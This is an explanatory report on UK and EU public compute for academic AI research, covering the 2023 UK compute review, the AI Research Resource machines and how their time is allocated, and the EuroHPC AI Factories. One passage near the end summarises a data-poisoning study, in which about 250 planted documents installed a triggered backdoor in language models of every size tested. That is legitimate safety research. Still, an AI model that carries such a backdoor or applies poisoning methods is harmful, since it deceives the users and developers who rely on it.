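# UK and EU public compute programmes for academic AI research

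## What public compute is, and what the UK's 2023 review asked for

Public compute is computing power that a state pays for, wholly or in part, and allocates by public rules instead of selling at the market price. In the UK and the EU, it mostly means supercomputers at universities and national research centres. Researchers apply for time, reviewers judge the applications, and successful applicants use the machines free of charge. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) defined compute as processing power, memory, data storage and a network assembled at scale, for tasks "beyond the capabilities of everyday computers".

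An ordinary central processing unit (CPU) can do almost any job, a few steps at a time. An accelerator does many simple calculations at once, and the most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed for drawing images. AI models need accelerators at two stages, training and inference. In training, developers repeatedly feed the model data, measure its errors and adjust its internal numbers, sometimes on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. UK research bodies award time for both in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one accelerator in use for one hour, so a group that holds 100 chips for ten days uses 24,000 GPU hours.

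### Why a university cannot simply rent

Anyone can rent accelerators from a commercial cloud, a company that sells computing over the internet, and researchers like doing so for small jobs. According to *so you want to build a world leading ai leading economy*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin of a UK report on research infrastructure for AI, academics valued the cloud because it spared them lengthy proposals and suited prototypes and sudden peaks in demand. The report also warned about data security, rising costs and path dependence.

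Price becomes a barrier as jobs grow. The UK government review describes a 2020 project in which researchers from Imperial College London and DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, used neural networks to approximate the many-particle Schrödinger equation, which is fundamental to chemistry. The project needed a grant of 850,000 GPU hours on JUWELS Booster, a German supercomputer. That is equivalent to running 1,000 GPUs continuously for about 35 days, and renting that time would cost £850,000 for every £1 of the hourly price per GPU. The review panel reported that the cloud was too expensive, the industrial partners could not give the project access to their internal systems, and no public machine in the UK could do the job.

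The cloud on offer also lacked suitable links between chips. When many accelerators train one model, each handles a share of the data or a slice of the model, and they must exchange results at every step, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle. The engineers of Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that followed the review, gave each chip its own 200-gigabit-per-second network card. In *Isambard-AI*, their technical account of the machine, McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024) add that dedicated, tightly linked chips within a single data centre can be hard to find in some public clouds. They were describing their own machine and had a case to make. Cloud companies can build such clusters, and OpenAI used 10,000 GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2020, but few universities have the budget to order one.

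### Capacity, access and control

Capacity is how much compute exists. At the start of 2023, for example, UK researchers had fewer than 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips on public machines. The A100 was the standard AI accelerator at the time.

Access means who may use the compute and on what terms. UK researchers could then bid for time on LUMI, a large European machine in Finland, but they would have no direct access to Jupiter, a more powerful machine the EU was planning in Germany.

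Control means having the power to make decisions about the machine and its parts. Some university and health service teams used Cambridge-1, a UK supercomputer owned by Nvidia, for free but had no say over it. The UK government's review panel called such arrangements "ad hoc, preferential" and warned that important public research could not depend on them in the long term.

### Two measures of one machine

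Engineers measure computing speed in flops, floating-point operations per second. An operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops.

The count is hard to interpret without knowing the precision of the numbers. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant digits, which a climate or engine simulation needs because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. An 8-bit number can take only 256 different values, but that is precise enough for much of the arithmetic in neural networks, and chips process short numbers far faster than long ones.

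Isambard-AI's speed is therefore described in two ways, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put its 5,448 GPUs at over 21 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic for training language models, and at over 250 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic. The phrase "21 AI exaFLOPS" comes from the first figure. The Top500 ranks supercomputers twice a year using Linpack, which times how long a machine takes to solve a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. It lists Isambard-AI at 216.5 petaflops, roughly a hundredth of the 8-bit figure.

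Most of that gap comes from the difference between the chip's 8-bit and 64-bit speeds. NVIDIA lists a peak for each chip of 3,958 teraflops (trillions of operations a second) in 8-bit arithmetic and at most 67 in 64-bit, a ratio of 59. The remaining factor of about 1.7 is the ratio of the theoretical 64-bit peak of 5,448 such chips to the measured Linpack result. The 8-bit peak also assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero and which works only if programmers have thinned out the model in a suitable pattern. Without sparsity the peak halves, to about 10.8 exaflops for the whole machine. Isambard-AI is also not an "exascale" computer in the usual sense, which requires one exaflop in 64-bit arithmetic. Its Linpack result is a little over a fifth of that.

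The Top500 ranking compares scientific machines well but misses much of the world's AI compute, so it is a limited guide to AI capacity. Isambard-AI stood 11th in November 2025. A year later a new South Korean machine entered in 12th place with 342.6 petaflops (翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*), so Isambard-AI now ranks lower than that. The leader of the list, China's LineShine, has no accelerators. AI data centres are taking the new hardware, and the November 2026 list had the fewest new systems in 33 years (Shilov, 2026, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*).

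### The 2023 review and its evidence

Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, announced the UK government's Future of Compute Review at London Tech Week in June 2022. Ministers wanted to know what compute the country would need over the next decade, which cost-effective measures would give researchers and industry internationally competitive machines, and how compute could help make the UK a "Science Superpower". The review's panel reported in March 2023.

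Zoubin Ghahramani chaired the review. He was a professor of information engineering at Cambridge and a vice president of research at Google. ITPro's *UK gov to launch ten-year compute review* also lists him as director of Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories. He disclosed his Cambridge and Google roles by signing his letter to ministers with both titles. Google sells cloud computing, and the panel called for a growing role for commercial cloud, but the panel's largest requests were for publicly funded machines, which are a substitute for what Google sells. The other members were Sue Daley of the trade association techUK, Shaheen Sayed of the consultancy Accenture, Graham Spittle of Edinburgh University and Anne Trefethen of Oxford.

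The panel found that the UK held 1.3% of global compute capacity in November 2022. This figure appears to rest on Top500 data, in which case it measures 64-bit performance on listed machines and is of little use for judging AI capacity. The UK ranked tenth in the world on the same data, but in 2005 it was level with Japan and behind only the United States. The UK's most powerful public system, ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, ranked 28th.

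For AI, the chip count is the better evidence. In a footnote to the UK government review, the panel listed 456 A100 chips on a machine called Tursa, 320 on Wilkes3 and 208 on Baskerville, 984 in total. The three systems were separate, so no single job could use all the chips together. The chemistry project would have needed all of Tursa for 78 days, assuming an hour on one of its chips was equivalent to an hour on one of the German machine's.

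The panel compared the UK's 984 public GPUs with those in two public machines abroad: Leonardo in Italy, with about 14,000 A100s, and Perlmutter in the United States, with about 6,000. AI researchers shared both machines with researchers in other sciences. The panel also looked at companies, which ran their clusters only for AI. OpenAI used 10,000 GPUs in 2020, and Meta used 21,400 A100s in 2022, nearly 22 times the UK's public stock. These figures describe the position in early 2023, and companies have since moved to far larger clusters.

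Evidence of unmet demand was weaker. Managers of the public machines reported that most were full or oversubscribed, and one Cambridge system had no free time for the next six months. But the panel acknowledged that the facilities did not routinely collect data on failed applications, and that the evidence that scarce compute was driving AI researchers out of universities and the country was anecdotal. The panel could show that the UK had few chips and that researchers kept them busy, but it had to rely on judgement to estimate how many more they would use well.

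### What the panel recommended

The UK government review ends with ten recommendations, several of them on skills, security and energy use. The recommendations most directly about AI capacity and the related planning include sizes or dates.

| Recommendation | Size or content | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Research Resource | At least 3,000 top-specification accelerators | Summer 2023 |
| Exascale, first phase | At least 250 petaflops | Immediately, with a launch in 2023 |
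| Exascale, second phase | At least 1 exaflop | 2026 at the latest, within two years of the first phase |
| Strategic vision | Ten-year plan for all public compute | 2023 |
| Roadmap | Steps and priorities for carrying out the vision | Spring 2024 |
| National coordinating body | Advice on investment, help for users, data on supply and demand | 2024 |

The panel recommended that the AI Research Resource give any UK AI researcher individual accelerators for small experiments, and award large blocks of time for ambitious projects through frequent competitions open to companies as well as universities. Because big machines take time to build, the panel suggested that the government rent commercial cloud computing in the meantime and use the experience to plan its own purchase.

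The panel based its figure of 3,000 chips on the existing UK supply, other countries' investment, and the needs of large training runs. It used two language models as reference points. French researchers had trained BLOOM on 384 A100s for four months, and Chinese academics and a start-up had trained GLM-130B on 768 A100s for just over two months. Each run took about 1.1 million GPU hours. With 3,000 A100s, UK researchers would have had 26 million GPU hours a year, and could have repeated BLOOM's training in about 16 days if they used every chip and lost no efficiency.

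The 3,000 accelerators would have been a large step for academics, but only a seventh as many chips as Meta was using in 2022. The panel cited a suggestion by the AI company Anthropic that the US public sector would need about 100,000 top-specification GPUs to compete with private laboratories. On the review's figures, 3,000 accelerators could support serious university research on large models, including models of the size that academics elsewhere had managed, but could not have brought the UK's public sector level with the leading companies.

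The panel separately asked for an exascale machine to serve climate scientists, engineers and others who need 64-bit arithmetic, with accelerators so that AI researchers could use it too. It estimated that the machine would take 18 months from contract to operation, and gave the cost of comparable machines as about $600 million for Frontier in the United States and €500 million for Jupiter. No UK money was in place when the panel reported, but the government soon announced a £900 million fund and built an AI machine larger than the one the panel had proposed.

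### The argument over governance

The review discussed capacity at length and access in some detail, but said little about what public authorities should do when someone uses a great deal of compute to build a dangerous system. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* called this a missed opportunity. Its five signatories, who wrote in their own names, were Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. They welcomed the AI Research Resource, which several of them had supported in evidence to the panel.

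They observe that the most advanced models need very large amounts of compute and can develop abilities that their makers did not predict. Data, algorithms and talent are hard for a government to track, but compute hardware is easier because it sits in few places, is easy to count and is hard to copy. A government could therefore oversee the riskiest development by watching only the largest users, and leave nearly all other research alone.

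Four proposals follow from this. The AI Research Resource should have tiers of access, so that a group asking for more compute must show responsible use or submit its system to outside scrutiny. Companies should report training runs above a very high threshold, perhaps in a voluntary pilot at first, and might later need a licence. Firms that sell very large amounts of compute should check who their customers are, as banks do to prevent money laundering. The AI Research Resource should also give academics access to large models trained by private laboratories, as well as to chips.

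Whittlestone and colleagues complained that the panel had given the risks one short paragraph and no practical recommendations. The paragraph does contain one concrete suggestion, that the government could fund research into technical ways of monitoring and verifying the compute behind advanced AI systems, but the panel left it out of its ten recommendations.

The narrower approach has a reasonable defence. Ministers had asked about needs, investment and growth, and the government was preparing a separate white paper on AI regulation. Reporting duties for AI companies and customer checks by cloud providers are rules for private firms and have little to do with buying a research machine. A panel of five compute experts would also have been an odd group to draft them.

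The defence fails for the other two proposals, tiered access and access to existing models, because both concern how to run the AI Research Resource, which the panel itself devised. The panel had also received versions of both before it reported, in Heim and Anderljung's *UK Future of Compute Review Call for Evidence GovAI Response*. The proposal on model access also deserved an answer because it bears on how far more chips would help. An academic who wants to examine a company's newest model needs access to that model, which 3,000 accelerators do not provide. The company could give researchers access over the internet at much lower public cost, but it would keep control of the model and could decide how much of it they see.

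## The UK's AI Research Resource: machines, allocation and results

The government set up the AI Research Resource (AIRR) on the 2023 panel's recommendation. It began with two university supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Zenith has since replaced Dawn. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, awards time on the machines jointly with the department responsible for AIRR. This was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until 2026 and is now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

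### The machines

Isambard-AI supplies most of the capacity. It cost £225 million and started up in July 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026). It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a 72-core CPU with an H100 GPU. In the university's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, Simon McIntosh-Smith, director of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, values one chip at about £25,000. At that price, the chips would account for about £136 million, three-fifths of the total cost.

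The University of Bristol built the machine quickly. In late 2023 the university had no data centre or operations team, and by August 2025 outside users were working on the full system, according to the timeline in its *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*.

Dawn had 1,024 Intel GPUs. The AI minister told Parliament that about 400 of them were running for early users in July 2024, a year before AIRR formally opened (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). By January 2026 Dawn had supported over 350 projects, and the government announced £36 million to make Cambridge's AIRR capacity six times larger by the spring. Its press release, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful as government* (2026), gives no unit for the increase.

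That money paid for Zenith, which Cambridge launched on 10 June 2026 with the chipmaker AMD and the computer manufacturer Dell. Invited users got early access in August, and UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith on its main entry route on 15 October. The partners did not reveal the precise specifications at the launch (BeBeez, 2026), but Zenith probably has 576 GPUs. The TOP500 lists an unnamed Cambridge machine, installed in 2026, with AMD's MI355X GPUs and 156,672 cores, a total that includes the 256 compute units in each GPU. According to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, each Zenith node, one of the separate computers in the cluster, has eight GPUs and two 64-core CPUs, which the TOP500 would count as 2,176 cores. The listed total is exactly enough for 72 of these nodes, so the machine is probably Zenith.

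If so, Cambridge now has fewer GPUs than before and can offer about 5 million GPU hours a year, down from 9 million on Dawn. But the new chips are much faster, and each has 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as a GPU in Isambard-AI. The amount of computing in a GPU hour depends on the chip, so an award of 10,000 hours on Zenith provides more computing than the same award did on Dawn.

### Funding since 2023

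The £900 million the government announced in 2023 was for both AIRR and the exascale machine. In November 2023 ministers put AIRR's first phase at £300 million, and UKRI promised "at least a thirty-fold increase" in the UK's AI supercomputing capacity in *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. By February 2025 the notice for AIRR's evaluation contract (Contracts Finder, 2025) described AIRR as a £250 million programme.

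Labour won the July 2024 election and the following month withdrew £1.3 billion of the Conservatives' spending plans, which interrupted the next phase. Press reports at the time put the sums at £800 million for the exascale machine planned for Edinburgh and £500 million for AIRR. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, recounts that the two parties argued at length over whether the Conservatives had ever allocated the money for Edinburgh. Work on Isambard-AI and Dawn went ahead.

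Labour reversed course in January 2025, when it promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. In July, DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) committed over £1 billion to that expansion and up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The tracking website *UK public-sector AI compute* uses a target of 420 AI exaFLOPS, twenty times Isambard-AI's 21, and lists 22 as built. Reaching 420 would take about 106,000 chips of the type in Isambard-AI, or a smaller number of newer ones.

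The largest step so far is a £750 million machine that the Prime Minister announced at London Tech Week in June 2026. It is separate from the Edinburgh machine, which has the same budget. In its *Expression of Interest* (2026), an invitation to potential hosts, DSIT planned a first phase for early 2028 and the full service for the financial year 2029/30. The budget includes £400 million for new kinds of chip, mainly for inference, and £350 million for established hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure.

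DSIT also decided in advance that it would control who may use the machine and set the terms of use, while the host would run the site.

Most of the twentyfold expansion must therefore come between 2028 and 2030. Some capacity could be added earlier, since the government also plans a cloud service and, as Narayan told Parliament in January 2026, a £250 million procurement for AIRR's next phase. The commitments made in 2023 were dropped after the next election, and the UK must hold another by August 2029, before the planned expansion is complete.

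### How researchers get time

UKRI has offered time through several routes, which differ mainly in the size of the award. Researchers apply through one website, AIRRPortal. The terms in the table come from UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* and *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, and from the government guidance *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* and *AI open access call* (2026). The last column shows how many chips could run continuously for the whole period on the largest award.

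| Route | Who may apply | GPU hours | Period | Largest award in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | 10,000 | 3 months | 5 |
| Rapid Access | UK-registered small and medium-sized organisations developing AI products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | 9 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | UK researchers, with academic projects led by lecturers or above | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 34 |
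| Open access call (closed July 2026) | UK researchers and AI developers, with the same rule for academic leads | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 160 over a year |

Awards of up to a million GPU hours have also gone to national "AI for Science" missions, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. On 17 July 2026 the government added a cloud access call to its web page *AI Research Resource* (2026).

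None of the four routes in the table pays cash, so an academic group must fund salaries from other sources. For companies, the free computing counts as a subsidy, and the rules cap its value at a percentage of the project's eligible costs. For a small company, the cap is 70% for industrial research and 45% for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. The company must fund the rest itself.

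Gateway is quick by the standards of research funding. A member of the delivery team reads each application, and UKRI aims to award hours every two weeks and to give successful applicants access about a month after they apply. Applicants who have never used AIRR get priority. A group that uses more than 90% of its hours with time left in its award can ask once for another 50%.

For the larger Innovator and open access awards, applicants review one another. Each receives about five rival proposals, and anyone who misses the review deadline loses their own application. UKRI assigns the proposals so that nobody's scores can affect their own ranking. It then sorts the applications into three tiers and gives compute time to the top tier first, drawing lots if there isn't enough for every application in it. Any remaining time may go to the middle tier, again by lot. Gateway also uses tiers and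 lots.

For the Innovator route, UKRI also expected applicants to have already used a smaller AIRR award. Newcomers had to spend the first month showing that their work could run at scale, for instance by using at least 10,000 GPU hours, before UKRI released the rest of their allocation.

The open access call offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of the 47.7 million the machine would supply if all 5,448 chips ran every hour of the year. The actual supply is lower because machines need maintenance and chips stand idle between jobs. The hours on offer were enough for five awards of the maximum size, which would have used 7 million, or for minimum-size awards to 160 groups.

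A single large award provides 1.4 million GPU hours, which is substantial by academic standards. Training BLOOM in 2022 took 1.1 million GPU hours on slower chips.

### Government priorities and reserved time

Academics must now fit their projects to government policy more closely than at first. In the Innovator call, UKRI was "particularly keen to hear from" projects that served the government's missions, such as economic growth and clean energy, but the assessment criteria did not require projects to do so. In the 2026 open access call, the first criterion was fit with one of six priority areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. Even Gateway applicants must now explain how their work supports the industrial strategy or another policy priority.

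The change affects computer scientists less than it might seem from the list, because "AI for scientific discovery" includes developing new algorithms. Scholars outside the sciences have more reason to complain. The six areas do not include the arts and humanities, although Salmon reports that Technopolis, a consultancy that studied demand on the ministry's behalf, found that AI-related research grew faster there than in any other academic field, by over 200% in five years.

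Some compute time goes to users outside these competitions. In the summer of 2025, the Sovereign AI Unit, a government body set up to strengthen the UK's AI industry, ran a pilot call for researchers. It sought people who had already done frontier AI research on GPUs and could show that they were limited by compute rather than expertise (*Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025)). That favoured established groups over newcomers. The government's Sovereign AI Fund, which has around £500 million, also combines investment in companies with access to public compute, as Narayan (2026) explained to Parliament in *Sovereign AI Fund*.

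One of the companies it supports, Prima Mente, received a million GPU hours on Isambard-AI for models of Alzheimer's disease. The whole Innovator call had a budget of 2 million GPU hours. The AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, also uses Isambard-AI for its research.

UKRI's guidance for applicants does not state how much time the government reserves for these users, so academics can see how much each call offers but cannot work out what share of the machine is open to them. Together, the Innovator and open access calls offered 10 million GPU hours, about a fifth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year, and academics had to compete with companies for them. The rest of the machine's time covers Gateway, Rapid Access, AI for Science, the Sovereign AI companies, the AI Security Institute and any idle time.

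UKRI and the ministry may pause any project in the Innovator or open access calls to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". They promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling.

### What the evaluation found

The ministry published its first evaluation of AIRR in November 2026. The consultancy London Economics studied the programme's set-up and first period of operation, partly through a survey of users, and called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The great majority of surveyed users thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

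These answers show that users value the machines, but not how much AIRR changed, because a survey of users excludes unsuccessful applicants and cannot show what the successful groups would have done without an award. Some would have rented cloud computing or used a smaller machine. Users also have a reason to praise a programme that gives them free computing time.

Where UKRI draws lots between applications of similar quality, chance alone separates the winners from the losers, as in a medical trial. An evaluator could run a better test by following both groups for a few years and comparing their papers, software and products.

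A companion report by London Economics estimated that UK spending on AI compute returns £6 for every £1 of public money. Isambard-AI had been in full service for little more than a year, so most of that return must still be a forecast. The consultancy's *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026) had five years of operation to draw on, and put the return on that older machine at £8.30 per £1. The lower figure for AI compute is not evidence that AI machines are a worse investment, because the two programmes are at such different stages.

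### Is there enough capacity?

London Economics found that capacity was enough to meet demand during the period it studied, but the University of Bristol reported in 2026 that every call for time on Isambard-AI had been oversubscribed.

Calls can be oversubscribed while the machine has unused chips. A call is oversubscribed when applicants ask for more hours than UKRI has put into it, and UKRI put only about a sixth of a year's hours into the largest call. Groups may also use fewer hours than they win, which leaves chips free. The evidence also covers different periods. London Economics looked at the early months, and warned that demand was already starting to strain capacity as the Sovereign AI programme handed out more time.

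Oversubscription is weak evidence of need when computing time is free. Bristol also has an interest in a larger successor to its machine. UKRI now handles applications centrally and could publish the hours that applicants requested, won and used in each call, which would fill the data gap the 2023 panel noted.

Technopolis tried to measure demand across the UK, but the figures Salmon reports from its study are inconsistent. According to these figures, UK demand is currently 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year and will rise to 1.1 trillion by 2031, and national programmes meet about 15% of current demand. Even 33 billion hours would require 3.8 million H100s running all year, close to the 4.1 million H100-equivalents that *UK public-sector AI compute* gives for the US frontier data centres tracked by the research group Epoch AI. Meeting 15% of that demand would take about 5 billion hours a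 year, a hundred times what Isambard-AI could supply.

An error by a factor of 100 would explain the mismatch. If demand were 330 to 400 million hours, 15% would be 50 to 60 million, close to the maximum of 57 million that Isambard-AI and Dawn could supply together. Alternatively, the 15% might describe the survey respondents' habits rather than a share of all hours. Either way, the totals are not reliable enough to use for planning.

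Technopolis acknowledged that the way it invited survey responses probably over-represented existing users of national machines, so the true national share may be lower than 15%. The survey also found that national facilities provide just under a third of academics' AI computing and matter more to academics than to industry.

### Two projects on Isambard-AI

By mid-2026 Isambard-AI had served about 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users, according to the University of Bristol. The projects needed very different amounts of computing time. A Manchester team used 384 GPU hours, or eight GPUs for two days, to adapt an Nvidia weather model to map air pollution. A Bristol group that teaches models to understand human movement from video had used 180,000 GPU hours.

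UK-LLM, led by Pontus Stenetorp of University College London, is one of the largest academic projects. The team is building language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, with partners including the Welsh-language unit at Bangor University. Commercial developers have little reason to serve languages with so few speakers, and most of their models centre on American English. The team also wants to know how far a language model learns general patterns and how far it memorises its training text. That requires knowing exactly what the text contained, which is easiest when researchers train the model themselves. The project has used more than half a million GPU hours, equal to running all of Isambard-AI for about four days.

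The AI Security Institute used the machine to study data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Developers train language models on trillions of words from the open web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could plant documents that teach a model a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain proportion of the training data, and so would need more poisoned documents to attack larger models, which learn from more text.

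The team tested this by training models of different sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), with poisoned documents mixed into the data. Model size made almost no difference, as about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor across the range. The researchers had to control the training data from the start, so they needed chips to train their own models and could not have used a company's finished one.

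## EuroHPC and the EU's AI Factories

The UK pays for AIRR on its own, while EU countries buy many of their research supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a public body in Luxembourg that the EU set up in 2018. The European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members sit on its board, according to EuroHPC's January 2026 presentation *AI Factories Update*.

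### How governments share a machine

A country that hosts a EuroHPC supercomputer must pay much of the cost itself. The EU pays about half the purchase price of the largest machines and half their running costs. For mid-range machines and upgrades, it pays 35% of both. The EU contributes €578 million, or 47%, of the €1.23 billion combined budget for the purchasing programmes in the presentation.

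The funders of an AI Factory's machine share its computing time in proportion to what they paid. Marek Kasztelnik, who coordinates an AI Factory in Kraków, describes this arrangement in *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026), a study by the German think tank Interface. EuroHPC and Poland each pay half the cost of the machine, and each allocates half of its capacity. EuroHPC opens its half to applicants from across Europe, while Poland sets the terms for its own.

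The split matters most to companies, because giving them free computing can count as a subsidy, as it does on AIRR. EU law exempts EuroHPC's half from the usual restrictions on subsidies. Each government needs its own legal scheme for the other half, and Poland had not settled one by July 2026.

In January 2026 EuroHPC had eight machines in operation with 30,324 GPUs between them, more than five times as many as Isambard-AI. Leonardo in Italy has about 14,000 and MareNostrum 5 in Spain has 4,480. LUMI in Finland has most of the remaining 12,000 or so, and five smaller systems have the rest.

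JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich, was not yet in that total. It has 24,000 GH200 chips, the type used in Isambard-AI, according to Interface's *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025). EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER came fifth in the November 2026 Top500 and that a second exascale machine, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027.

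### From supercomputers to AI Factories

EuroHPC built its first machines for science in general. In June 2024 EU governments amended its founding regulation to make AI one of its tasks. The amendment (Official Journal of the EU, 2024) lets EuroHPC buy supercomputers designed for AI and add AI hardware to existing ones. It also calls for "fair access opportunities" to these machines. The new machines should mainly serve the development and testing of large AI models, and the EU may cover up to half of their purchase and running costs (Agence Europe, *EU Council validates position on use of supercomputers for development of AI*).

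According to the Council of the EU's *Boosting AI with supercomputers*, an AI Factory needs a supercomputer, a large data centre and services for AI developers. These services include programming help, training courses and access to datasets.

EuroHPC has selected 19 factories in 16 countries, along with 13 "antennas", which are national support centres without their own supercomputers. Antenna staff advise local users and arrange remote time on a partner factory's supercomputer.

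Most of the factories do not yet have the machine they were chosen to run. In January 2026, ten were waiting for their first machine, six were offering an existing EuroHPC supercomputer until a new machine or an upgrade arrived, and three were relying on machines that EuroHPC had already planned. Of the planned machines, only JUPITER was close to opening. It is now running, so at least seven factories can offer computing time, six of them on older systems. Neither Polish factory was operating in July 2026, and EuroHPC planned to install Bulgaria's new machine by the end of the year (EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of Discoverer++* (2026)).

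The budget is usually given as €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. Interface describes this sum as already invested in AI factories, but EuroHPC uses the figure to cover all its supercomputing infrastructure as well as the factories. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the amount mobilised for factories and antennas at €2.6 billion. This money is to pay for 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade, which EuroHPC expects to increase AI computing capacity fivefold.

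### Two ways in

Companies and scientists apply for EuroHPC's share of AI computing time through separate routes. The terms below come from LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) and the presentations and studies above.

| | AI for Industrial Innovation | AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects |
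|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Companies. Small and medium-sized AI firms use it free, and others can pay | Scientists, public bodies, and companies in EU-funded research projects, all free |
| Amount | Playground: a small trial. Fast Lane: up to 50,000 GPU hours. Large Scale: more than 50,000 | A fixed number of node hours |
| Length | Fast Lane: up to 3 months. Large Scale: 3, 6 or 12 months | 6 months |
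| Speed | 2, 4 and 10 working days respectively | Access within a month of a cut-off date |
| Who decides | An industrial innovation group | Technical reviewers and expert peer reviewers |

EuroHPC's March 2026 presentation gives 12 months for science awards, but the call itself gives six, as does IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

A start-up can get approval for 50,000 GPU hours through the EU's AI Factories within four working days, while a UK researcher using AIRR's Gateway route waits about a month for 10,000.

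A university group that wants to train a model can use the science call to apply for time on LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 or MeluXina, a smaller machine in Luxembourg. If its first choice is full, it must pick another, which can mean extra work because LUMI's AMD chips and MareNostrum 5's Nvidia chips need different software. The group can get free help from EPICURE, a support project for EuroHPC users, or first apply for a small Development Access award to test its code.

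The group then has to apply by one of six cut-off dates each year. For the 30 October 2026 cut-off, access was due by the end of November and could last six months. A group that missed it had to wait for the 11 December cut-off and might not have started until January. Reviewers judge the proposal on its excellence, its innovation and impact, and the quality of its implementation plan. EuroHPC then makes awards in the order proposals arrived.

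First come, first served is simple, but it favours groups with staff who can write a proposal quickly. UKRI draws lots between equally good applications, so each has an equal chance. However, the EuroHPC criteria do not tie academics to a list of industrial priorities, whereas the UK's 2026 open access call did.

When the award ends, the group must submit a report, acknowledge EuroHPC in its papers and help publicise the results. A group that needs a larger allocation can apply for Regular Access or Extreme Scale Access. Regular Access lasts 12 months, and a decision takes up to four months. A decision on Extreme Scale Access takes up to six months.

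### What 145 million node hours means

EuroHPC opened its machines to users in December 2021. By January 2026 it had awarded 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 each. These projects came from all the sciences, and the totals don't show how many applicants were unsuccessful.

The figure is also hard to compare with the UK's GPU hours. A node hour is one whole computer in use for an hour, however many GPUs it contains. EuroHPC's GPU nodes have 3.9 GPUs each on average, but two-thirds of its nodes have only CPUs. The total is therefore somewhere between zero GPU hours, if every award was for CPU nodes, and about 560 million, if every award was for GPU nodes. It also combines hours on A100s with hours on much faster chips.

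### Research machines with a commercial aim

The EU justifies the factories largely by what they will do for start-ups and industry. Interface's 2025 study assessed whether the factories suit that purpose. It compared the 13 factories that EuroHPC had selected before October 2025 on their hardware, access rules, consortium members, and the surrounding region's score on the EU's innovation scoreboard.

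Interface found that universities and research institutes dominate the consortia behind the 13 AI Factories it examined. Research institutions alone lead the consortia in Sweden, Greece and one of the Polish factories. Interface counts ten factories with a university or research partner and two without, which leaves one unaccounted for. Only slightly more than half have a partner from the private sector or one that supports companies, and only three offer introductions to investors and other funders. Nine of the 13 cover at least five industries, so few specialise in what their region does best.

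The hardware also suits research better than large-scale commercial development. Interface judged the sites adequate for medium-sized models, with tens of billions of parameters. Developers used LUMI and JUPITER to train TildeOpen, a language model with more than 30 billion parameters. Swiss researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on Alps, a public machine outside EuroHPC with 10,752 GH200 chips. Leading companies were training models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and xAI's Colossus cluster already had 200,000 chips in 2025.

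This is mostly good news for academics, because people who know research run the machines and the machines suit research jobs. It is less direct evidence about companies, because Interface counted partners, not hours of use, and start-ups can be the main users of a supercomputer that a university runs. Access rules may matter more than consortium membership. Interface pointed out that a firm with a cloud account can add chips whenever it needs them, while an AI Factory user whose award runs out has to apply again.

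Eight months later, the think tank Interface responded to critics who argue that the programme's public machines will lack commercial users because Europe has few companies training the largest language models. Interface argued that those companies are a small part of the market. Its researchers interviewed ten organisations in Poland for about 45 minutes each: the Kraków factory's host, four research bodies and industry associations, and five start-ups working in health, space and defence.

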